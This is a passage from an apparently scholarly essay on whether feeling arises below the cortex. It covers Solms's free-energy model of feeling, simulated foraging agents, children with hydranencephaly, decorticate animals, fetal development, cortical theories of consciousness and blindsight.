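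$$p \ln\frac{p}{0.9} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.1}$$

This gives 0.31 for each need at the river, a total of 0.62. In the orchard it gives 1.36 for water and 0.11 for food, a total of 1.47. With $\gamma = 1$, the animal has a 70 percent chance of choosing the river. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 increases that chance to 97 percent, and lowering it to 0.25 reduces the chance to 55 percent.

Both plans meet 1.2 needs on average, so an animal that simply added its needs together would have no preference. The formula favours the river because plentiful food barely reduces the penalty for going without water. Suppose that the animal sets off, and then either hears running water or sees a dry riverbed:

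| Situation | Chance of water at the river | $G$ for river | $G$ for orchard | Probability of choosing river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off | 60% | 0.62 | 1.47 | 70% |
| Hears running water | 90% | 0.31 | 1.47 | 76% |
| Sees a dry riverbed | 20% | 1.67 | 1.47 | 45% |

On Solms's theory, hearing the water would feel good and seeing the dry riverbed would feel bad. But the probabilities in the last column can't represent these feelings by themselves. They depend only on the difference between the two scores, so two excellent plans could have the same probabilities as two terrible ones. *Born to act* describes a version that avoids this problem by making precision fall as the plans' average expected free energy rises. Under the simplest such rule, $\gamma$ is 1 divided by the average score. It starts at 0.96, rises to 1.12 at the sound of water and falls to 0.64 at the sight of the dry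 riverbed.

"Uncertainty" is also a slightly misleading name for what the formula penalises. If water were certain to be absent, the risk for that need would be 2.30, the highest possible value in this example, even though an animal sure to die of thirst is not uncertain in the ordinary sense. Solms's theory gives the right answer here only because he measures uncertainty against a built-in expectation of survival.

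The final score also adds the penalties together, so the animal still trades one need against another at some rate. Solms and colleagues accept that any agent must end up with a single score, but say that the agent's model keeps the needs separate until then. Route-planning software can also store time and cost separately before it ranks routes, but that is no reason to think it experiences them as different qualities.

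### What the artificial agents have done

Solms and colleagues describe an agent with three competing needs in a simple virtual world. One part of the software simulates the world and the agent's body. The agent receives only limited sensory readings from this part and sends back only its actions, so it has to infer, for instance, how hungry it is. They call the boundary between the agent and the simulation a Markov blanket, a layer through which all influence between a system and its surroundings must pass. The agent prioritizes one need, chooses a plan, and adjusts the plan as its confidence changes. It cannot talk, so nobody can ask it how it feels.

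That article contains no experimental results. Largely the same team has published some elsewhere, without saying whether the agent is the same one. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent benefits from attending to its most urgent need. The agent's world is a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Hunger and thirst grow at every step and can kill the agent. Suffocation grows while the agent stands on water and eases elsewhere, but is never fatal. A fourth bodily signal carries no useful information.

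The agent has a fixed amount of sensory precision. One version spread this evenly across its bodily needs, so that each reading was correct 65 percent of the time. Another directed more of it to whichever need seemed most urgent, which made that reading 90 percent accurate and the rest about 57 percent. Over 11 layouts of the grid, the second version survived to the end of 41.4 percent of its trials, compared with 19.9 percent for the first. A version that attended to its least urgent need did worse than both. About half the second version's advantage disappeared when the planner could not use the sharpened signal, so much of the benefit came from planning.

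These results support one part of Solms's theory, that giving priority to one need at a time can help an agent stay alive. They do not test whether changing confidence is a feeling, and Grimbly and colleagues do not claim that their agent feels anything. The researchers varied the precision of the agent's senses but kept $\gamma$ the same for every version (16 according to the main text, 1 according to the supplement). The probabilities of the agent's plans still changed as the scores changed. The researchers also switched off the part of the score that rewards gathering information, so the agent never explored just to become less uncertain.

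### The hedonic place preference test

Animals learn to spend time where they have found food, which can be explained without appealing to feeling. Their return to places where they received a drug such as cocaine is more striking, because the drug meets no nutritional need. Even zebrafish do this. Many scientists infer that the animal likes or wants the feeling the drug produces. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, whose participants included Merker and Birch, this "hedonic place preference" test was chosen as the most convincing single test of whether a non-human agent is conscious.

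Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass this test. Experimenters would place a misleading signal in one part of the virtual world, identical to readings that had reliably preceded relief of a need. The agent should infer that relief is available there, prioritize that need and keep returning until the unmet need grows large enough to override the mistake. Solms and colleagues do not report running this test, so the place preference remains a prediction, unlike the survival results.

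They also anticipate the objection that, if the agent kept returning, the experimenters would have shown only that they could distort a reward signal that programmers had put there. The agent would behave as if it had feelings, but its programming would fully explain its behavior.

Solms and colleagues reply that human addiction could also be described as a hijacked reward signal, one that evolution put there, yet nobody concludes that addicts feel nothing. Behaviour with no mechanism behind it, or with a mechanism that no process had designed or shaped, would be impossible. They think the right question is whether the mechanism behind the behaviour could reasonably be a basis for feeling.

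Solms and colleagues don't treat passing the test as proof of experience. They describe a "zombie" with a faulty sensor that registers the drug as food. It would keep going back for the drug, and so pass, without any uncertainty or experience. Another zombie would detect at once that the drug contained no nutrition, stop going back and fail. They conclude that the test could even be dropped, because an agent that has been pushed away from its preferred state and has to infer its condition under uncertainty would already have the relevant mechanism.

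Their reply defeats the argument that programmed behaviour cannot involve feeling, but it doesn't establish that this particular program feels. We have other reasons to believe that addicts feel, including what they tell us and how closely their brains resemble our own. For the agent we have only the mechanism, so the case that it feels depends entirely on Solms's theory.

Solms and colleagues rely heavily on the agent's indirect access to its body, which they say gives it a subjective point of view. But a thermostat also has only indirect access to the room's temperature, through a sensor that can be wrong. Solms himself warned in 2019 that "subjectivity" and "consciousness" are not synonyms. Indirect access explains how the agent can be mistaken about its needs, but it doesn't explain why the mistake would feel like anything.

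They also argue that pleasure and pain are special. If two people's experiences of red and green were swapped, their behaviour might stay the same, but someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would make fatal choices. As they concede, this shows only that if a state is felt, its role limits how it can feel. It gives no reason to think that every state with that role is felt.

### If a small program meets the conditions

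Solms and colleagues think it should be possible to engineer a system that feels, and that agents of this kind may plausibly feel something, a conclusion many readers would find absurd. If they are right, researchers may already be causing suffering in agents run on ordinary computers. In Grimbly and colleagues' main comparison, each version of the agent went through 35,200 trials, and the version with evenly spread attention died of hunger or thirst in about 28,000 of them.

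Letting $\gamma$ vary in those agents would be a small change to the program, and it is hard to believe that this change alone would separate a program that suffers from one that doesn't, though a defender of the theory could say that the agents fell short because $\gamma$ was fixed. It is easier to conclude that Solms has described some of what feeling does in animals but left out part of what makes it felt. Damasio might say that the missing part is a living body mixed with its nerves, and Seth also ties feeling to life. Neither has shown that feeling requires life or a living body, so there is still a small chance that the program feels.

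An emulated brainstem warrants more concern than the grid agent because it would copy circuits from animals that probably feel, including any features that Solms's equations omit but a simulation can reproduce. His theory also helps to rank emulated fragments of the brain. Neither the sleep switch nor the aggression attractor alone meets its criteria for feeling, because neither weighs several needs or checks whether a plan is working. A model of the hypothalamus and midbrain would meet them if it regulated several needs, gave one priority and monitored whether its actions were working.

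A brainstem emulation might register serious need just because it lacks a body. In a living animal, pressure sensors in the arteries send fewer signals to the nucleus of the solitary tract when blood pressure falls. If builders left that input silent, the simulated nucleus could respond as though the animal were bleeding to death.

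## Children and animals without a cerebral cortex

If feeling arises below the cortex, a person or animal without a cortex should still be able to feel. Some children are born with almost no cortex, and physiologists have removed it from rats, cats, dogs and monkeys. Hardly any of these children can speak, and none can describe an experience, so the argument depends on what we can infer from behaviour and on how much of the brain each child or animal has left.

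### What hydranencephaly destroys and spares

In hydranencephaly, most or all of a child's cerebral hemispheres disappear before birth, for example after a stroke in the womb. Fluid fills the space, and the skull has a normal shape. Merker explains that the loss mainly affects tissue supplied by the arteries at the front of the brain. Arteries at the back often keep some cortex alive, especially at the lower rear of the brain, on the underside of the temporal lobes and along the midline. The brainstem survives, and the thalamus and basal ganglia often do too.

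Hydrocephalus is a different condition, in which fluid squeezes the cortex without necessarily destroying much of it. Stories about people who live normal lives with "virtually no brain" usually concern hydrocephalus, so they provide little evidence about life without a cortex.

Babies with hydranencephaly can look healthy at first, and doctors sometimes miss the condition for months. Most later develop cerebral palsy, and many have seizures. In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) plotted the survival of 357 people with the diagnosis and found that a small, fairly constant share died in each age bracket. The oldest was 33. The data came from an online support group. Parents whose baby died within days were probably less likely to join, so the curve may overstate survival.

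Doctors have often assumed that these children are unconscious. *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, a 1994 task force statement, lists severe congenital malformations among the causes of that state. Aleman and Merker complain that the task force included hydranencephaly without giving evidence. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, describes a 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly whose face showed joy when she heard music. The case report still classed her as vegetative on the assumption that consciousness requires cerebral hemispheres, even though her behaviour raises the question of whether it does.

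### Watching the children at home

The best-known clinical study is *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (1999), by Alan Shewmon and two colleagues. They examined four children with hydranencephaly who lived with families that had bonded with them. All four had small remnants of cortex, and neurologists had predicted with complete certainty that each would remain in a vegetative state. According to Coppola's summary, the children played with toys and told them apart, had musical preferences, and grew anxious around strangers. Shewmon and colleagues concluded that all four were conscious. They also argued that the usual prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom everyone presumes to be unconscious gets little of the attention that development requires.

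Merker spent a week in 2004 with five families at Disney World and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. He saw them smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to what was happening. A familiar adult could build up a game that took a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some of the children used a switch to activate a favourite toy.

Brian Key and two colleagues object in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that Merker neither analysed brain scans of these five children nor tested their senses. Without scans, nobody can say how much cortex each child had. This serious gap also affects the largest set of observations, the survey Aleman and Merker ran in 2006 and 2007.

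They recruited 108 primary caregivers through the support group, which Aleman had founded, and a related website. Around 90 people answered a typical question.

| Question about the child | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 9% |
| Can your child hear? | 93% |
| Can your child see? | 31% (and 39% "sometimes") |
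| Does your child smile? | 89% |
| Does your child recognise certain voices? | 88% |
| Does your child understand any specific words? | 34% |
| Does your child reach for objects? | 26% |
| Does your child say and use any words meaningfully? | 14% |

Caregivers who love a child may interpret the child's behaviour more generously than a stranger would. Aleman and Merker reply that biased parents would have given more flattering answers. Many parents would like to report that their child gives hugs, but 74 percent said theirs did not. Almost any chance movement could count as turning to a sore spot, yet 91 percent said they had never seen their child do this.

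These answers suggest that the caregivers did not invent behaviour, but they give less reason to trust the caregivers' interpretations. When asked how their child showed pain, 70 of the 85 who wrote an answer mentioned crying or something similar. They could have reported the crying accurately and still been wrong that it expressed pain. The 14 percent who reported meaningful words may have been generous about what counted as a word, or some of their children may have had more cortex than others.

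The caregivers' answers about pain fit a child who feels terrible without knowing where it hurts, but they fit a crying reflex equally well. They are also slightly hard to reconcile with Merker's own theory, in which the midbrain maps the body and pain signals reach that map. Aleman and Merker point to the children's severe motor disabilities and poor sight, which may explain why the children do not rub an injury. These disabilities less clearly explain why the children do not even turn towards one, since 86 percent of caregivers said their child turned towards sounds.

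The survey also asked about blank, unresponsive spells like those of absence epilepsy. Sixty percent of caregivers had seen them, and most of those caregivers found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that the child can only be coming back to consciousness. However, caregivers can see only that the child has become responsive again, and the dispute is about whether this responsiveness involves experience. Nobody had recorded the children's brain activity during these spells.

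*Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a blog post, proposes looking for REM sleep, the stage of vivid dreams, as a sign of consciousness. The mother of Nikki, an eight-year-old with hydranencephaly, reported that her daughter's eyes often moved rapidly during sleep. This is weak evidence because the brainstem helps generate REM sleep, so its outward signs could appear whether or not the child dreamed.

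### Could the leftover cortex be responsible?

A cortex-centred theorist can argue that any feelings these children have come from their remaining cortex. Merker answers that this tissue is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus. He and Aleman also point out that it usually includes some visual cortex but hardly ever auditory cortex. If the remaining cortex explained the children's abilities, they should see better than they hear, but caregivers reported the opposite.

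The brainstem explains this pattern more easily. In these children, its hearing pathways are intact, but the optic nerve, which depends on the damaged arteries, often is not.

Only the hearing evidence gives this argument much support. A child with a damaged optic nerve will see poorly even with a perfect visual cortex, so poor sight doesn't show whether the remaining cortex works. Good hearing without auditory cortex shows that the brainstem can detect sounds and direct responses to them, but not that the child experiences the sounds. It also doesn't show whether surviving cortex along the midline, where the anterior cingulate lies, contributes to the children's emotions.

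Cases of children with no cortex at all would settle that question, but the reports are few and brief. Coppola describes a three-year-old girl whose scans showed no remaining cortex, according to the specialists who read them. She could not walk without support, and her EEG was flat and slow. She recognised her mother's voice, played with her, laughed and cried, and seemed to feel pain without locating it. One clinician told Coppola that she "definitely felt emotions". Much of this comes from private correspondence. White accepts the subcortical interpretation but acknowledges that scans cannot fully confirm that the cortex is gone.

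Examination after death is more reliable. Coppola cites an older case in which pathologists found no neocortex. The child had been in a vegetative state with rigid limbs, but could learn from rewarding stimuli. The child also made sounds and turned their head in apparent discomfort.

In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper reported a more extreme case, a girl with anencephaly, in which the hemispheres never develop properly. Microscopic examination after her death showed no brain tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus had not worked. Gamper had filmed her, and Merker stresses that she smiled in the way humans do. Because she had no cortex, her smile shows that the brainstem can produce a human expression of pleasure, though the expression alone does not show that she felt pleased.

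### Rats, cats and monkeys

Surgeons can choose what to remove from an animal and check afterwards what is left. Ian Whishaw's 1990 review, on which Merker relies, describes rats that lost their cortex and recovered. In an ordinary cage, they look normal to a casual observer but not to an expert. They climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. Both sexes can mate, and females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups. Rats without a cortex do as well as intact rats on several learning tests, but they fail at more complex learning and are poor at hoarding food.

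Philip Bard showed in 1928 that cats without a cortex fly into a rage at very mild provocation. In the 1970s, Bjursten and colleagues removed the cortex from kittens. The animals moved about with apparent purpose, found their way by sight and touch, and learned to choose between two visual patterns in a T-shaped maze. Coppola adds that such cats are indistinguishable from others for the first month of life, after which differences, mostly in social behaviour, become more obvious.

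White describes a classroom test in which Panksepp had 16 graduate students each watch a pair of rats for half an hour. One rat had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had undergone sham surgery that left its brain intact. When Panksepp asked which rat lacked a cortex, 12 students chose the wrong one because they took the livelier, more inquisitive rat to be normal.

White concludes that emotion is stronger without the cortex to restrain it. The students do seem to have been responding to a real difference between the two rats, because if all 16 had guessed independently, the chance of 12 or more errors would have been about 4 percent. The test shows that the damaged rat was more active, and that observers with some training misread this as a sign of a complete brain. We should therefore be cautious about impressions of how alive or engaged an animal seems, and about the impressions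 visitors form of children with hydranencephaly.

Removing the cortex so early gives the rest of the brain time to reorganise. Coppola raises the same possibility for children with hydranencephaly, whose subcortical structures might have taken on work that the cortex normally does, perhaps including whatever produces experience. A grandmother wrote to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini about a child with hydranencephaly. In her letter, which he reproduces in *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, she similarly suggested that there must be a difference between losing connections and never having had them.

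Evidence from animals operated on as adults partly answers this objection. Coppola finds that rats and cats behave in surprisingly similar ways whether they lost the cortex as newborns or as adults, although early removal better preserves some abilities, such as maternal care. After adult removal, animals still show fear, anger and restlessness, and still eat, mate and learn simple associations, but in most reports they no longer express joy. If expression indicates feeling, an adult brain without its cortex may lose more of its pleasant states than its unpleasant ones.

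The evidence is thinnest for primates, which rely more heavily on the cortex. In 1914, Karplus and Kreidl removed both hemispheres, one after the other, from a series of monkeys, seven of which lived longer than a day. One lived for 26 days before dying of dysentery. It walked, hopped, scratched itself and startled at another monkey's call. Another took off a bandage and pulled itself up by the bars of its cage. Several made what the experimenters called cries of pain, often with no facial expression. Autopsies sometimes showed small remnants of cortex.

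In a 1956 study that Coppola also reviews, Travis and Woolsey removed the whole neocortex from two adult macaques. One could right itself and walk, though cautiously because it was blind. The experimenters were mainly interested in movement, and the monkeys did not have time to recover fully. Their behaviour gives some reason to doubt that an adult primate without a cortex is necessarily unconscious, but it was much more limited than that of the rats and cats.

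### Adults who lose their cortex

Massive damage to both hemispheres usually leaves adults in a vegetative state, but this is weaker evidence that experience needs the cortex than it seems, because these patients do not show what losing the cortex alone would do. Coppola reviewed the cases that medical textbooks cite and found that most were caused by poisoning or metabolic failure. These causes rarely damage only the cortex and can also injure the thalamus and the structures around it.

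This weakens the objection, but it doesn't make the cases evidence for the other side. No adult is known to have lost the entire cortex, kept everything else intact and gone on behaving as the children do. Coppola suggests that a mature brain, whose parts have adjusted to signals from one another, may depend on its cortex in ways that a brain that grew up without one does not. The Sprague effect is an example of losing one part of the brain suppressing another.

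Schiff (2005) notes that a few patients who remain in a vegetative state produce fragments of behaviour that seem to come from isolated networks surviving in the brain, so a single laugh or word is poor evidence of awareness. The children's behaviour is more coherent. Their caregivers report that they quieten for family, stiffen or withdraw when strangers touch them, and call out when left alone or in need of a clean nappy. These responses connect what is happening around the child with what the child needs, as Merker's theory predicts.

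### Cutting lower

In a decerebrate animal, a surgeon has cut through the brainstem, or just above it, disconnecting the hypothalamus, thalamus and basal ganglia from the nervous system below the cut. If such an animal still seems to show emotion, either feeling needs even less of the brain than Merker thinks, or apparent emotion is weak evidence of feeling.

Key and colleagues take the second view. They cite an old observation that many apparently meaningful responses also occur in decerebrate animals, in children who lack the midbrain as well as the cortex, and in ordinary adults under ether. The adults are the most informative because they can report after waking that they felt nothing. However, a drug that blocks memory could produce the same report.

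Nigel Pedersen, replying to the blog post about REM sleep, points out that babies with anencephaly smile and cry, startle at unexpected sounds, reject unpleasant food and become agitated when hungry. He thinks they are clearly not conscious and attributes all of this behaviour to circuits that maintain basic bodily functions. A subcortical theorist could cite the same behaviour as evidence that the babies are conscious. Both views predict it, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which is right.

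In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger used the same form of argument to conclude that the spinal cord could feel. He had pulled the foot of a headless frog and seen the frog tuck it under its belly, as an intact frog in pain might do. Almost nobody accepts his conclusion now. Friedrich Goltz, who experimented on frogs soon afterwards, was more cautious. He thought that an animal that fails to respond to a stimulus probably doesn't feel it, but that we can conclude nothing from a response.

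Goltz's rule is too strict, because it would also stop us from attributing pain to a dog. But the frogs and the decerebrate animals do show that crying, grimacing and pulling away are weak evidence of feeling, since circuits that probably feel nothing can produce all three. Learning a maze, raising young and responding differently to familiar people are better evidence, because they require an animal to combine several kinds of information over time. Decorticate animals can do these things.

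This sorting weakens the case for feeling in children with hydranencephaly more than in decorticate rats. Crying and smiling are among the behaviours caregivers agreed on most, and a brainstem may be able to produce both automatically. Recognising voices is stronger evidence, but Scientific American reports Michel's argument that even this could occur without experience, because unconscious processes drive much of what people do. Solms says the evidence that these children feel is the same as the evidence that dogs and cats do, but dogs and cats have a cortex like ours as well as behaviour like ours.

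### Fetuses and newborns

The brain develops roughly from the bottom up, so for a while a fetus has a fairly mature brainstem beneath an immature cortex. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, use this to estimate when feeling begins. They think the arousal system and the PAG together are the least that a brain needs for feeling, and they trace the growth of both:

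- **Weeks 6 to 8 of pregnancy:** The first neurons of the raphe nuclei and locus coeruleus appear, and the area that will become the PAG begins to acquire its chemistry.
- **Week 19:** The PAG has receptors for several transmitters, including opioids.
- **Weeks 23 to 28:** Movements like those of REM sleep appear. The fetus stops reacting to a repeated vibration and reacts again to a new one.
- **Weeks 28 to 40:** Regular cycles of sleep and waking take shape, and the fetus withdraws from unpleasant stimuli.

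They consider the evidence before week 28 too weak for a strong claim and conclude that a primitive form of feeling probably begins in the last third of pregnancy.

The timetable doesn't help decide between the two kinds of theory. Sal-Sarria and colleagues report that bursts of activity linked to connections between the thalamus and cortex appear from about week 24, so a fetus in the last third of pregnancy has some working cortex as well as a working brainstem. They stress that the cortex still has little myelin, but they argue that the brainstem can support feeling without much myelin. If so, a shortage of myelin cannot by itself rule out a contribution from the cortex.

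In a related argument, White claims that newborns' emotional expressions must come from below the cortex, because babies cry, calm down and turn towards things from their first hours, months before the cortex controls their movements. This is reasonable as a claim about expressions, but a cortex that does not yet control the face might still receive signals and take part in feeling.

In a commentary on Merker's review, the paediatrician K. J. S. Anand recalls that doctors once wrongly thought babies were insensitive to pain and routinely operated on them without adequate anaesthesia. Anand attributes this partly to the idea that pain requires a mature cortex and partly to a definition of pain on which people learn what it is through early injuries. Taken literally, the definition is circular, because babies would have to feel pain to learn what it is but could not feel it until they had learned.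 The possibility of subcortical feeling has since been considered in farm policy. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, a scientific opinion on pregnant livestock, discusses Merker's theory as part of its evidence.

### How much brain is enough

*The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* says that research "demonstrates unequivocally" that the cortex-centred view is mistaken. Coppola concludes only tentatively that subcortical structures are enough for basic experience. Even that conclusion concerns everything below the cortex, which includes much more than the brainstem. The table compares what survives in the main cases.

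| Case | What survives | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Decorticate rats and cats | Nearly everything except the cortex | Mating, play, care of young, simple learning |
| Most children with hydranencephaly | Brainstem, often thalamus and basal ganglia, usually some cortex | Laughing, crying, recognising voices |
| Cats with everything in front of the hypothalamus removed | Hypothalamus and brainstem | A full display of rage |
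| Gamper's patient | Brainstem, and a thalamus that did not work | A human smile |
| Decerebrate animals | Brainstem, or only its lower part | Separate responses that resemble reflexes |

Behaviour becomes simpler as less of the brain remains. The best evidence of feeling, such as learning and caring for young, comes from animals that kept the thalamus and basal ganglia. Merker accepts that some of these animals' behaviour depends on the basal ganglia and basal forebrain. There is also some doubt about how much brain one group of rats had left, because Key and colleagues say that Merker first cited them as decorticate and later described them as having nothing above the midbrain. Rats with nothing above the midbrain would be much stronger evidence for his theory than decorticate rats.

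The hypothalamus seems to matter as well. Coppola reports that cats that keep their hypothalamus can display complete rage, whereas decerebrate cats cannot. Merker's claim is consistent with this because his "brainstem" includes the hypothalamus, neighbouring structures, the midbrain and everything below it. Readers who take the word in its usual narrower sense may think he has shown more than he claims.

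The evidence gives real but limited support to the view that a mammal can feel without a cortex, and very little to the view that the medulla, pons and midbrain can feel by themselves. An emulation that joins the midbrain to the hypothalamus, thalamus and basal ganglia is therefore a more serious candidate for feeling than an emulation of the PAG or the brainstem alone.

How builders obtain the fragment could matter too. If they copied an adult brain and deleted the cortex, the result would resemble Karplus and Kreidl's monkeys, which suddenly lost their cortex after the rest of the brain had developed to work with it. If they let a simulated brain develop without a cortex from the start, it would be closer to a child with hydranencephaly and might be able to do more.

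## The case that feeling needs the cortex

Cortex-centred theorists mostly study people who can describe their experiences, which a decorticate rat cannot do. They compare brain activity when someone notices a stimulus with activity when the same stimulus goes unnoticed. They have built up a large body of evidence, but most of it is about vision, and the weakest step in their case is extending it to feeling.

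### How a sight becomes conscious

If an experimenter flashes a word on a screen and immediately covers it with a pattern, people often report seeing nothing, although their brains still process the word. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments of this kind. The first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be the same whether or not the person notices the stimulus, but the activity differs by 200 to 300 milliseconds. If the person notices the stimulus, activity suddenly grows and spreads, especially to the prefrontal and parietal cortex. If not, it gradually fades, though this may take more than a second.

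Global workspace theorists call this sudden spread "ignition". Signals travel up from the sensory areas through fast connections. If they are strong enough, slower connections running back down amplify them until the activity sustains itself. The active cells inhibit others in the network, so one content dominates at a time. Memory, planning and speech can then all use it, and on this theory that wide availability makes it conscious.

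The late timing seems to matter for sight, hearing and touch. In one experiment, software learned to distinguish noticed from unnoticed stimuli by their brain activity, and the late pattern it found was similar for all three senses. In other experiments, a cue that arrived up to 900 milliseconds after a faint flash could still make people see the flash. Early activity in the sensory areas therefore doesn't determine whether somebody will have an experience.

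Bernard Baars, who proposed global workspace theory in 1988, suggested that the workspace's main structure was the arousal system running from the reticular formation to the thalamus. Mashour and colleagues object that this conflates the level of consciousness, which the reticular formation controls, with its content. They place the workspace mainly in the cortex and give the brainstem an enabling role.

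Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that a sight becomes conscious when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the resulting loops sustain it, even if the frontal cortex never receives it. Some EEG evidence supports this. Noticed stimuli usually produce a negative wave at about 260 milliseconds and a later positive one. When people report having seen something that was irrelevant to their task, only the earlier wave appears, so the later wave may reflect using the information rather than seeing it. Mashour and colleagues reply that the irrelevant stimuli may have been available to consciousness without entering it.

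Higher-order theorists think that a state becomes conscious when another part of the brain, usually the prefrontal cortex, represents it. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham designed to isolate this step. Volunteers judged whether a briefly flashed shape was a square or a diamond, and whether they had seen it. By changing the delay before a masking pattern, the experimenters created two conditions in which people identified the shape almost equally well but reported seeing it more often in one. Only activity in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex differed. Experiments that match performance rule out the explanation that people had better information in one condition, but they usually change reports of seeing by only a few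 percentage points.

Reporting an experience may itself require the prefrontal cortex. Some researchers therefore infer what people see from involuntary eye movements instead of asking them. Freeman and colleagues say that many of these studies still find prefrontal activity when the recordings are sensitive enough, though the philosopher Ned Block doubts that this settles the question.

Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, argue instead for a "posterior hot zone" in the parietal, occipital and outer temporal cortex. When researchers wake sleepers and ask whether they were dreaming, the EEG recorded before a "yes" differs from the EEG before a "no" most clearly towards the back of the brain. Losing the frontal cortex has surprisingly little effect. One man, known as Patient A, toured a neurological institute with two distinguished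 neurologists after most of both his frontal lobes had been removed. Nobody noticed anything unusual for more than an hour, until someone drew attention to him.

Boly and colleagues also cite head injuries. Among patients still in a vegetative state after a year, 98 percent have damage to the back of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the hemispheres. Frontal damage doesn't predict who will recover. But surgeons have cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy without making people unconscious, so the damage in vegetative patients is probably a sign of more widespread injury.

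### From seeing to feeling

The table applies these theories to a burnt hand.

| Theory | What makes the burn hurt | Where in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Many systems gain access to the signal of injury | Mainly frontal and parietal areas |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback loops sustain the signal | Areas that process touch and pain |
| Higher-order | The brain represents itself as being in that state | Mainly prefrontal cortex |
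| Posterior hot zone | Cells that specify the sensation become active | Parietal touch areas |

None of these accounts explains why a burn feels bad instead of just hot. A workspace theorist could say that another system evaluates the injury and the workspace makes that evaluation conscious. The evaluating system could even be in the midbrain and include the PAG. The PAG would then help determine that a burn is bad without feeling anything, and a simulated PAG alone would contain the evaluation but no suffering.

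Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown developed a similar view of fear in 2017. When someone meets a snake, what LeDoux calls a survival circuit, which includes the amygdala, hypothalamus and PAG, makes the person freeze and the heart race. LeDoux and Brown argue that this activity is not felt. They think fear begins when cortical networks combine signals from the circuit and the body with memories, knowledge of snakes and a representation of oneself, so that the person is aware of being in danger. In their view, the same networks make sights conscious, and fear differs from sight because the networks receive different inputs.

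Drugs that calm frightened rats often do little for people with anxiety disorders, perhaps because they quieten the survival circuit without relieving the feeling. People whose amygdalae have been destroyed on both sides can still panic when they breathe air rich in carbon dioxide, so the amygdala can't be the only source of fear. That result is compatible with subcortical theories, since the brainstem also detects carbon dioxide.

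LeDoux and Brown set a standard for fear that a newborn with no concept of itself in danger couldn't meet, though it might still be in a terrible state. LeDoux has since allowed for simpler kinds of consciousness, including a bare kind that requires no knowledge of oneself and doesn't depend on the parts of the prefrontal cortex that only primates have. This allows for feeling in many more animals, but it doesn't locate feeling in the midbrain. The bare kind matters more for welfare than fear in LeDoux and Brown's sense, because an animal can suffer from distress without understanding it.

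The neuroanatomist Bud Craig traced a pathway for pain, temperature, itch and other bodily signals from the spinal cord through the thalamus to the back of the insula. He proposed that the back of the insula maps the body's condition, and that the insula combines this map with emotional and social information as signals move forward. The front of the insula then produces a unified sense of how one feels at the moment. If he is right, people who lose both insulae should lose most of their feelings, which is a more specific prediction than the general theories make.

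### Reacting to things nobody sees

Blindsight is the best evidence that complex behaviour can occur without the experience that usually accompanies it. Phillips argues that blindsight is only severely degraded conscious vision. To test this, researchers compare two tasks. In one, the patient says whether a light appeared. In the other, a light appears in one of two time intervals, and the patient must choose which.

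Signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their willingness to say "yes", measures sensitivity as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

- $H$ is the proportion of trials with a light on which the person says "yes".
- $F$ is the proportion of trials without a light on which the person says "yes".
- $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The two-interval task uses the same formula, with "the first interval" in place of "yes". $H$ then covers trials on which the light came first, and $F$ those on which it came second. Comparing two intervals doubles the signal but increases the random noise by only $\sqrt{2}$, so the theory predicts

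$$d'_{\text{two-interval}} = \sqrt{2}\, d'_{\text{yes/no}}$$

An ordinary viewer who picks the correct interval 75 percent of the time should therefore answer about 68 percent of yes/no trials correctly, if they aren't biased towards either answer. People with blindsight do much worse on yes/no trials than their two-interval scores predict. They have information about the light but can't use it normally to say whether they saw anything. In another experiment, a patient known as G.Y. was right 75 percent of the time about what was in his blind field, yet he did not bet more on his correct answers than on his mistakes.

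These results are hard to explain as ordinary dim vision, though yes/no scores would also fall if the standard for saying "yes" drifted from trial to trial. Scientific American mentions similar conditions in hearing and smell.

People with blindsight can also distinguish emotional expressions on faces they say they can't see. Marco Tamietto and colleagues found that the facial muscles and pupils of two such patients reacted to unseen expressions. The signals may reach the amygdala through the superior colliculus and thalamus, bypassing the damaged visual cortex. Subcortical circuits therefore seem able to produce parts of an emotional reaction to something a person doesn't consciously see.

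However, people who don't notice an angry face might still feel uneasy because of it, just as people often feel uneasy without knowing why. A better test is to ask people how they feel. Piotr Winkielman and colleagues showed volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a drink. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more after the happy faces, but their ratings of their own mood did not change.

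Winkielman and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge take this as evidence of unconscious emotion. The result suggests that the brain can treat something as good or bad without producing a feeling people can report. But a mood questionnaire could miss a slight or brief feeling, and pouring a little more to drink is a much milder reaction than fleeing in terror. The experiment supports cortex-centred theories only indirectly, because every volunteer had a working cortex and the result doesn't show where a stronger feeling would have arisen.

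### Pain in the cortex

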